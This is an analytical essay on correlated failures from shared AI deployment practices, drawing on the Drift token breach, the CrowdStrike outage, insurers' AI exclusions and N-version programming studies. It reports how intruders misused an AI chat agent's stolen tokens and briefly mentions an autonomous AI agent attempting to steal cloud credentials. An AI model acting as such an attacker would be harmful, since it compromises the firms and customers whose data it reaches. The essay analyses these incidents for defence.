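The number of safety failures is not fixed. If one of forty hospitals sends out a letter that omits the patient's blood thinner, the other 39 are no less likely to do the same. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this limit. They note that nothing stops every film award from going to the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Their argument about jobs is therefore no reassurance about copied safety checks.

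Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem also doesn't apply directly, because it depends on firms competing for the same candidates, and hospitals don't compete to catch an error. The nearest equivalent is when a patient takes a faulty letter from one hospital to another. The second hospital's check adds much less if both hospitals use the same template.

The argument for combining algorithms applies much better to safety. If a pharmacist at one hospital checks letters for missing medicines, a consultancy could add that check to the template for all forty hospitals. A good shared playbook could then catch more errors than most hospitals' own procedures. But the consultancy would first have to learn about the check, and the hospitals would need time to carry out every check the consultancy collected.

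The argument about learning also applies here. If all forty hospitals drop a test because it found nothing in its first year, none of them will discover that it would have caught a serious error in the second. A few hospitals that kept running it could warn the others if they shared their results.

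## The Salesloft Drift breach and the CrowdStrike outage

pymetrics' clients rejected applicants over four years, and nobody knows how many of those rejections were mistakes. The breach of the Drift chatbot in August 2025 and the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024 are clearer failures, and each hit hundreds of firms within days. The firms had a supplier in common in both cases. Some of Drift's customers escaped because they had set it up differently, but CrowdStrike's customers could do very little to keep the faulty update off their computers.

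### How intruders got the keys to customers' records

Drift is an AI chat agent that firms put on their websites, mainly to talk to potential buyers. Many firms connected it to Salesforce, the software where they keep records of customers, sales and support requests. To connect the two, a firm gives Drift a token, a string of characters that works like a key. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it from any computer until it expires or someone cancels it.

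Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises what investigators found at Salesloft, the company behind Drift. Intruders had access to Salesloft's code repository from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

Google threat analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders then copied large amounts of data from many firms' Salesforce records between about 8 and 18 August. Because the customers shared one component, Salesloft and Salesforce could stop the theft for all of them at once by cancelling the tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, the analysts added that the intruders had also got into a very small number of email accounts connected to Drift, and advised all customers to treat every connected token as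 compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both could be right, because 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers and some of the 700 lost nothing. By September, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the attack had reached them, and more than 20 of them were cybersecurity vendors.

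### Broad access that lasted too long

The Drift breach was possible because firms had given an outside tool broad, long-lasting access that worked from anywhere. The intruders did not need a flaw in Salesforce, and the chat agent's AI did not malfunction. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a description of similar attackers, who avoid custom malware and act as authorised users.

Cloudflare (2025) shows how broad the access could be. The company, which sells internet security and other services, used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. But the stolen token also gave the attackers access to the text of its support cases, where customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access keys in the stolen text, saw no suspicious use of them, and replaced them all.

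Zscaler, a security company, stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, but it planned to keep the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The intruders used the token in the meantime, the company's security chief told CyberScoop (*Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*).

Cloudflare now replaces the keys for its outside tools every week. The intruders first logged in at Cloudflare four and a half days before the main theft, so a weekly replacement would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the two. Even then, it might not have stopped the theft, because the intruders could perhaps have taken the new key from Drift as well. The main theft took just over three minutes, so intruders who started it right after logging in would have finished before the next replacement on almost any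 schedule.

The breach could also have spread by contagion, from one victim to the next. The intruders searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, including those of the victims' own customers. When Google first published its findings, its incident responders had not seen anyone use these credentials in the cases they were investigating. The known losses therefore come mostly from the common cause.

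### Why Okta's stolen token did not work

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, had also connected Drift to Salesforce, and the intruders obtained its token too. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the intruders' attempts to use the token failed because Okta's Salesforce system accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

This is Okta's account of its own logs, and Okta sells security products, but the other evidence is consistent with it. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of IP addresses, so a customer could allow those and block the rest. The intruders' addresses, which Salesloft also lists, were different. Okta found that the failed attempts on its system matched the signs of the attack that Google had published. Zscaler concluded afterwards that it should limit the addresses from which outside tools can connect.

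Okta's escape suggests a test for any failure that hits many firms at once, which is whether firms with the same component but a different practice would have escaped. Okta and Zscaler used the same vendor and faced the same intruders in the same month, but only Okta escaped. The comparison is fairer than most because both are security companies, so general expertise doesn't explain the difference. But the two firms probably differed in other ways, and two firms are a very small sample.

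Some other customers also fared better because of how they had used Drift. According to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025), the security company had not connected Drift to Salesforce, and its Secureworks business had shut down its copy of Drift and all the connections in April. Neither business's Salesforce records were affected, but Sophos found that the incident had reached another company's system containing limited data about 20 customers. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that one mailbox had been exposed through Drift's email connection. A firm that closes one route can therefore still be exposed through another, or through a supplier's practices.

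A second attack two months later helps to distinguish the risk of using Drift from the risk of leaving tokens unrestricted. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that in October attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce. They had access to tokens for more than 200 organisations. Okta was a Gainsight customer but escaped again. It had required token restrictions for its most important outside software since late 2023. A firm that replaced Drift with a safer vendor in September but left Gainsight's token unrestricted would still have been at risk in October.

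Okta's defence might not have protected every firm if all of them had copied it. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, thought that the intruders had run one automated script against all their targets, and noted that they were not persistent. With hundreds of unprotected firms available, they had little reason to spend time on a protected one. Unlike an accidental failure, intruders can adapt to their victims' defences. If all 700 firms had restricted their connections, the intruders, who had already been inside Drift's own systems, might have looked for a way around the restrictions.

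### Did the firms copy the weak practice?

There is good evidence that many firms had the same weakness, but little evidence that they got it from one another. Restricting connections by IP address is slow, manual work, so few firms do it. Bradbury spoke of days and weeks of testing, and Okta also had to send its employees' traffic through a private network so they would connect from known addresses. Each vendor has to cooperate too, and many software vendors don't offer the restriction. Hundreds of firms could easily have skipped it independently because it was inconvenient.

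The security questionnaire that firms commonly send to new suppliers is a better candidate for a copied practice that failed. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, said that Drift had passed Zscaler's questionnaire "and probably hundreds, if not thousands of others", though the number is his guess. If firms ask similar questions and the supplier gives similar answers, firms may learn little more from hundreds of reviews than from one. A questionnaire about the supplier could also miss a weakness in the customer's own settings, such as a token that gives a chatbot access to far more records than it needs.

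Hospitals that all read one vendor's model card have the same problem. If a few Drift customers had tested what the token could reach, their results would have added more information than another hundred completed questionnaires.

### CrowdStrike's missing 21st value

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. The software frequently receives small files that describe suspicious behaviour. The file that caused the outage did not involve generative AI and was separate from the product's machine-learning models.

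CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch between a new type of file, which had room for 21 values, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. CrowdStrike introduced the file type in February 2024. The mismatch did no harm as long as a file accepted anything in the 21st place, because the program then never looked for that value. CrowdStrike used files of this kind in its tests and in the first four updates it sent to customers.

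On 19 July, an update required a specific 21st value. CrowdStrike's program tried to read that value, which didn't exist, and crashed. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. A second CrowdStrike program checked new files before release, but it also assumed there would be 21 values, so it approved the file.

The gap had therefore existed for nearly five months before anything triggered it. In its earlier *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike says it released the file partly because the previous updates had worked. Those updates had not tested the 21st value, because none of them had used it.

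### Which customers could have escaped?

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

CrowdStrike's customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main program, and a cautious hospital might have done so to let others discover any faults first. But this setting did not apply to the small files, so the hospital would have received the faulty one when everybody else did. Staying behind would have protected the hospital only if its version of the program was older than the one from February. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes also escaped, mostly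 by luck.

The test gives a different result here because Drift's customers could restrict a token, while CrowdStrike's customers had no setting that would have delayed this file. So many firms failed together because CrowdStrike's own practice was to send such files to everyone at once. To avoid the outage, a customer would have needed a different component, such as another security product or operating system. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected.

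Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that the outage disrupted about a quarter of America's 500 largest companies, including all the airlines on the list. More than half of the 500 used CrowdStrike, so at least half of those users avoided disruption. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and insures firms against their failure, notes that software companies mostly run Linux on their cloud machines and suffered relatively little.

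Customers' practices seem to have mattered more for recovery. Industries that relied heavily on physical computers took longer to recover than those that worked in the cloud, according to Parametrix. *CrowdStrike outage*, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that regulated firms recovered their most important services first if they had already worked out which systems those services needed. Firms also benefited from having rehearsed severe disruptions, including ones that hit several services at once, and from knowing which suppliers their own suppliers used.

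The FCA gives no recovery times for prepared and unprepared firms, and it has an interest in crediting its own rules, which require much of this preparation. But if it is right, the same official playbook helped many firms at once. Coercive pressure can spread useful safeguards as well as gaps. Rehearsing the loss of a service is particularly useful because a firm can do it without predicting the cause.

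### What the outage cost

Parametrix (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss per affected company was $44 million, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Healthcare companies lost the most in total, about $1.9 billion. Insurers would cover only a fraction of the $5.4 billion, and CIO Dive cites a separate estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion for insured losses.

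These figures show that the outage was expensive, but not that simultaneous failures cost more than the same number of scattered ones. Testing that would require comparing the outage with similar crashes on different days. The $5.4 billion is also a modeled estimate that leaves out the effects on other firms that depended on the affected companies, where much of the extra cost of simultaneous failure would probably appear.

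According to the FCA, some of the affected firms supplied services that other regulated firms needed, which made the disruption worse. But the FCA saw minimal harm to consumers in the end.

Failing together also had one advantage, because every victim needed the same repair. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, published instructions and scripts, and exchanged information with CrowdStrike, Google and Amazon. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software were back online. If hundreds of firms had suffered unrelated crashes during the year, each would have had to find the cause of its own. I still expect simultaneous failures to be worse for airlines and hospitals, whose customers and patients need somewhere else to go, but the loss estimates don't measure how much worse.

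### What staged updates can and can't do

CrowdStrike now tries each new file on a small group of computers, watches for problems, and then either sends the file to progressively larger groups or withdraws it. Customers can also choose when and where they install these files. The company corrected the mismatch, added checks that should stop a similar error from crashing a computer, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

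Microsoft urged the whole industry to prioritize safe deployment and disaster recovery, but part of the underlying risk remained. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows would need much more work before a robust security product could do without a component in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the entire computer.

A staged rollout works very well for a fault like this one. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike could have done this without knowing about the problem with the 21st value.

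Quiet errors are much harder to catch. Suppose an update causes letter-drafting software to omit a blood thinner from one letter in 200, and staff notice one in ten of these omissions. If one hospital tries the update first and sends 50 letters a day, it has a 16% chance of having noticed at least one omission after a week. It would need about three months for a 90% chance. Adding hospitals to the trial would speed up detection but expose more patients. After a short staged release, hospitals can therefore conclude that a dangerous update is safe, unless they also check the letters directly for omissions.

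Customers can undermine a staged rollout by copying one another. A hospital that waits a week before installing an update learns something only if other hospitals have installed it first. If all forty hospitals adopt the rule "wait a week", they will all install the update on the same day, before any of them has tested it. To avoid this, either the vendor has to choose which customers go first or the hospitals have to choose different delays.

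Delaying an update also carries risk. CrowdStrike sent these files quickly because they help its software recognise new kinds of attack, and a customer that waits goes without that protection. The right delay for a security update may be hours, while a hospital could wait weeks for a new version of its letter-drafting software and lose very little.

### Candidates from late 2026

There does not yet seem to be a well-documented case of several firms failing because they copied the same way of deploying AI agents. Two groups of attacks in late 2026 come closest. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports breaches at three software companies at a time when hackers were stealing tokens for AI services and using AI to speed up their attacks. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News,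 2026) reports that in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous AI agent trying to obtain the company's cloud credentials, while related attacks succeeded at two other companies.

Both resemble the Drift breach, but a common attacker could produce the same pattern among firms that shared no component or practice. Perplexity's escape is the more interesting lead, because it would closely match Okta's if Perplexity used the same software as the two victims but gave it narrower access. If Perplexity used different software, its escape would be little evidence about the role of practice.

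To find out, investigators would need to know which firms used a component, including those that lost nothing, how each had set it up before the attack, and whether the victims could have chosen the safer setting. Breach notices mostly come from firms that lost data. Okta had a commercial reason to publicise its escape, but a manufacturer that had restricted the same token would have had little reason to say so, and may never have noticed that anyone tried to use the token.

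## Insurers' exclusions for AI losses that strike many clients at once

Insurers have to judge whether failures cost more when they happen together than when they are spread out, and the loss estimates for the CrowdStrike outage don't answer that question. An insurer that could easily pay for fifty failures over twenty years may go bankrupt if all fifty happen in one week. Since late 2025, many insurers have asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI losses from their policies. But most of the known exclusions cover isolated errors as well as mass ones, so they don't clearly show that insurers fear correlated failures in particular.

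### Who has excluded what

Verisk's Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms that most American insurers build on for general liability insurance, which pays when someone sues a business over an injury, damaged property or a wrong such as defamation. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional amendments, which it describes in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). All three apply to harms that arise out of generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes all the kinds of harm listed above, CG 40 48 excludes only defamation and similar wrongs, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from a business's products or completed work.

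According to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*, the CG 40 47 exclusion defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The exclusion could therefore apply to one wrong answer from a chatbot as easily as to an error that affects a thousand firms.

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals against lawsuits. It also excludes claims about a client's AI policies and procedures, so a claim that directors adopted a careless oversight playbook would probably not be covered. Other insurers exclude any claim "in any way involving" the client's use of generative AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) criticises this wording as very broad.

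*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought to add AI exclusions to general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all use them yet (Phillips, 2026, *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*). AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In July, a Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

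Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not events that could cause "widespread" incidents at the same time, according to a Financial Times report recounted in Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. This distinction suggests that Chubb is concerned about simultaneous losses, not just about how often AI makes mistakes. Its guide for buyers, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, also warns that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic".

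### Why a reserve for six failures becomes a reserve for fifty

Pooling works because independent losses average out. In the earlier example, each of 100 firms has a 2% chance of failing. If that is the chance per year and each failure costs $1 million, an uninsured firm would have to hold the full $1 million to be able to pay in 99.5% of years, the level European rules require of insurers. If the firms fail independently, an insurer covering all 100 needs to hold enough for only six failures, or $60,000 per firm. With 1,000 independent firms, it needs enough for 32 failures, or $32,000 per firm. As the pool grows, the reserve per firm approaches the average loss of $20,000.

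Now suppose the firms share the oversight gap from the earlier example. In 1% of years, a rare event triggers the gap and about half the firms fail. The insurer must then be ready for 50 failures among 100 firms and 500 among 1,000, so it needs $500,000 per firm however many clients it signs up.

A bigger reserve costs money even in years without losses, because investors expect a return on it. Premiums in the table equal average losses plus an assumed 10% return on the rest of the reserve, with nothing added for the insurer's expenses. The frequent, mild trigger is the one described earlier, which strikes about once every seven years and makes about 14 firms fail.

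| 100 firms | Average insured failures a year | Reserve for 99.5% of years | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2 | $6 million | $24,000 |
| Frequent, mild trigger | 2 | $20 million | $38,000 |
| Rare, severe trigger | 2 | $50 million | $68,000 |
| Rare, severe trigger, mass events excluded | 1.5 | $5 million | $18,500 |

The first three rows have the same average number of failures, so the differences in premium come entirely from failures happening at the same time. The prices are invented, but they illustrate why an insurer might exclude mass events, as Chubb did. Excluding the mass event cuts average losses by only a quarter but cuts the reserve by nine tenths. A blanket AI exclusion also removes coverage for scattered failures, which the insurer could have covered cheaply by pooling them.

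An insurer that had seen only calm years would estimate that $5 million was enough even if its policies covered everything. It would then be short by $45 million.

### One loss of $400 million and a thousand linked ones

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's malfunctioning AI agent. He thought it could not absorb an AI provider's error that caused a thousand losses at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* gives his figure as 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims.

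Kalinich's comparison is partly about size, because it doesn't hold the total loss constant. A thousand losses of $400,000 add up to $400 million, which he says the industry could bear, while a thousand losses of $400 million add up to $400 billion. By the earlier estimate, even the CrowdStrike outage cost insurers only about one to four times as much as a loss he considers bearable.

When failures are spread out over time, an insurer can respond to the first by raising premiums, building up its reserve or making its other clients fix the problem. If all the failures come at once, the insurer has to pay claims from the money it already has.

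A mass loss can also drive insurers out of a market. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. They cite the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they say froze construction and grounded aviation. This supports the premise that failures cost more when they coincide, since the same $100 billion in damage spread over decades would be unlikely to cause such a panic. But the scenario is hypothetical, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

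Some of the worry about linked claims concerns a single client. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which passes a run of defective goods and causes thousands of identical claims. An insurer can limit that loss by capping what it pays the manufacturer, but a cap on each client does much less to limit the insurer's losses when hundreds of clients claim at once.

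### Insurance for single AI errors is growing

Some insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla and Embroker sell separate AI liability policies with limits from $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS. Premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found eight products that publicly offered cover for hallucination (false output from an AI model), but none that covered the combined losses when one AI provider's failure affects many clients. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, and advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at such providers for now.

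This contrast is the best evidence here that insurers see simultaneous failures as a separate problem. But it is based on what insurers advertise, and their contracts may differ. A single client that loses money because of a provider's failure might still have a valid claim under an ordinary policy that doesn't mention AI.

### What cyber-insurers learned from shared software

Cyber insurers met this problem much earlier. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* noted that an insurer may want to spread its risk over different hardware and software platforms. According to Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, Böhme and Kataria argued in 2006 that correlation between firms affects what insurers charge and hence whether they offer cover. Pal (2012), in *The Impact of Secure OSs on Internet Security*, modelled how switching operating systems, for example from Windows to a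 Unix-based one, spreads through a network by word of mouth, and asked how insurers could use their knowledge of that network to reward clients.

Insurers can diversify without asking any client to switch providers. Lopez and Nkameni advise them to balance their clients across cloud providers, as some insurers of climate risks limit how much they cover in one place. If 100 clients all depend on one provider, an outage can produce 100 claims, compared with about 25 if the clients are spread evenly across four. This works less well for AI because three providers dominate the market, and insurers can't reduce their combined exposure to them by swapping clients.

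In the same model, a client's loss also depends on its backup plan. If an outage lasts five days and the plan restores 60% of the business after the first day, the client loses 2.6 days of business instead of five, not counting the recovery afterwards. The model assumes that clients' plans work independently of one another, but copied playbooks could make that assumption false. When a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers found that their backups had been in the same building.

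Most of this work is about shared components. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) lists a common industry, region, software or server as reasons firms may be vulnerable at the same time, and a white paper by the reinsurance firm Gallagher Re warns about flaws in widely used AI models (Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). An insurer can learn which model a client uses by asking, but to find a shared oversight gap it would have to compare how its clients test and review AI.

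### Insurers as a source of playbooks

Insurers may also make their clients' controls more alike. Chubb's guide advises buyers to allow only approved AI tools, monitor how staff use them and confirm sensitive payments through a second channel. It also suggests asking which fraud controls the insurer expects and whether these will be "warranties". A warranty is a promise that the client may have to keep to be covered, so it would make a recommended control close to compulsory.

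Certificates could have the same effect. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, expects certification standards for managing AI to help insurers assess clients (Hemenway (2026), in *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Trout and colleagues want insurers to consider which standards a client has passed an audit for, and possibly to refuse cover to firms that don't meet a minimum standard. AIUC already links its cover to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard.

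This has good precedents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. According to Trout and colleagues, a project that pooled medical malpractice claims helped reduce deaths sharply.

But insurers can also spread a control that doesn't work. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes that firms in each industry insure one another, as shipowners have done since 1855, and lists human review of important decisions as one possible basic requirement. If these insurance pools didn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught, they could require every member to use the same weak check.

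Familiar security controls may not help much either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites a claim that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. The claim comes from an interview with the founder of a company that wants to sell insurers better evidence, so she has an interest in a high number.

### Do premiums reward difference or compliance?

Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on test results, the design of the AI system and its safeguards. A firm that met the standard would pay less, even if it did so in exactly the same way as every other client. The group also wants premiums to reflect accumulation, the risk that one event hits many policies. That could reward a firm for using an uncommon AI provider, but an insurer would need to know much more about its clients to reward uncommon oversight.

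In the example with 100 firms, such a reward could be large. If 50 of the firms replaced the shared controls with their own, which fail as often on average but independently, the insurer's reserve would fall from $50 million to $26 million. That would save the insurer $2.4 million a year in returns to investors, and it could pass on $48,000 a year to each of the 50 firms.

Suppose instead that all 100 firms earn a certificate that halves their average failure rate but leaves the shared gap in place. The reserve stays at $50 million, and the premium falls by only $9,000 per firm. Yet an insurer is more likely to reward the certificate, because it can check a certificate today and see the lower failure rate within a few years, while it may not discover the shared gap until something triggers it.

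### Other reasons to exclude AI

A lack of data could explain many of the exclusions, because an insurer that can't estimate how often a single model errs has reason to exclude AI losses even if every failure is independent. Marsh, another large broker, has seen "very limited claim activity to date", its chief executive said in October (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Mosaic, a specialist insurer, calls the output of language models "a black box" and has declined to cover them.

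Insurers also remember paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies that never mentioned hacking. They responded by excluding those losses and then selling separate cyber policies. They may likewise be excluding AI losses to avoid legal disputes and charge for the risk separately.

Insurers' coverage also doesn't closely follow known incidents. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, in which deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat. Only three insurance products or endorsements publicly covered it, while seven covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, even though drift caused none of the recorded incidents.

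Insurers also copy one another. Verisk supplies forms for roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to a law firm that PYMNTS cites, so filings by 60 groups reflect far fewer than 60 independent judgements about AI. The shared wording creates another correlated risk, because courts have not settled how broadly to read these exclusions. One influential ruling on the phrase "arising out of" could leave many firms without cover at once.

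## What more varied practice would buy

If copied playbooks make firms fail together, an obvious remedy is for firms to deploy and oversee AI in different ways. Software engineers came up with a similar remedy in the 1970s, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without talking to one another, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. This works well only if separate teams make different mistakes.

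### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given size.

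Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Then all 27 programs ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in a million cases. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed. Chance can't explain a difference this large, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

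About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that had been analysed all involved programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero, forgetting that the points also lie on a line if the angle is 180 degrees. Like the hospitals that don't check for a missing blood thinner, these students overlooked a case, and they did so without copying anyone.

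### The reply from the method's defenders

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment. Their main objection, which Knight and Leveson quote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, was that the students had programmed casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment, programmers had removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

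Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' earlier experiments, and that the critics had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

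Another critic argued that a system fails only if most versions give the *same* wrong answer, since otherwise it can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. This is true of a missile defence system but not of every system. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if the programs gave different results. A hospital could likewise send a letter to a doctor whenever two checks gave different results.

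The two sides also disagreed about how much a specification should prescribe. Knight and Leveson deliberately left how to solve the problem out of their specification. The one in the critics' experiment ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results that the system would compare. The researchers who ran that experiment concluded that they had overspecified part of the design, and Knight and Leveson thought the resulting programs were practically identical in design. A deployment playbook that prescribes every step would similarly leave firms little room to differ, even if each firm carried it out separately.

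However, the defenders were right that the method helps. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed about 700 times in a million cases on average, while a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. Variety therefore removed most of the failures but left far more than the theory predicted. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

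### Some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs by separate authors fail together. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

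Chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Two programs developed separately will still fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others. If their failures were independent, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

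Suppose programs fail on 2% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs both fail on 0.04% of them. But if 1% of inputs cause half of all programs to fail and the rest cause about 1.5% to fail, both fail on 0.27% of inputs, nearly seven times as many. The example of 100 firms with a rare, severe trigger uses the same numbers, with periods instead of inputs.

Firms' failures can be equally correlated whether the firms copied the same gap in a playbook or faced a case that everyone finds hard. Writing separate playbooks removes only the copied gap.

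### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all programmers draw on the same mix of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to come from a different method, such as a different programming language or way of testing. An input can then be hard under method A and easy under method B, and

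Chance that both fail = (average of *θ*ᴬ)(average of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ

If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of the errors in a hospital's letters are invented facts and half are omitted medicines. A nurse who reads for false statements misses 10% of the inventions and 90% of the omissions. A simple program that compares lists of medicines misses 90% of the inventions and 10% of the omissions. Each misses half of all errors, but only 9% get past both, compared with 25% if their misses were independent. With two nurses who read the same way, 41% would get past both, even if the nurses never spoke to each other.

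Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could count on a negative covariance in advance. They also warned that a very different method can be a bad choice if it is much weaker, because two copies of a good method may then catch more errors than a good method and a poor one.

Two recent experiments with AI programmers indicate which differences matter. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents, using 48 programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language made very little difference. Shape of Code counted 426 such cases among the Pascal programs alone, and 424 each for Python and Rust, so programs in all three languages failed on almost the same inputs. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures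 to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% if all five came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. This fits the evidence that AI models share many errors but not all of them. It also suggests that two firms gain little by writing the same checks in different words.

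### When every bank diversifies in the same way

A firm can also seek variety on its own, for example by splitting its work among several vendors. Nicholas Beale and colleagues studied the equivalent problem for banks in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). In their model, banks divide their money among assets that sometimes lose value, and a bank fails if its losses exceed what it can absorb. Spreading its money makes a bank less likely to fail, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, they fail at the same time.

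A simplified example has two banks and two assets. In a given year, each asset has an 8% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 80%, independently of the other asset. A bank fails if it loses more than a quarter of its money.

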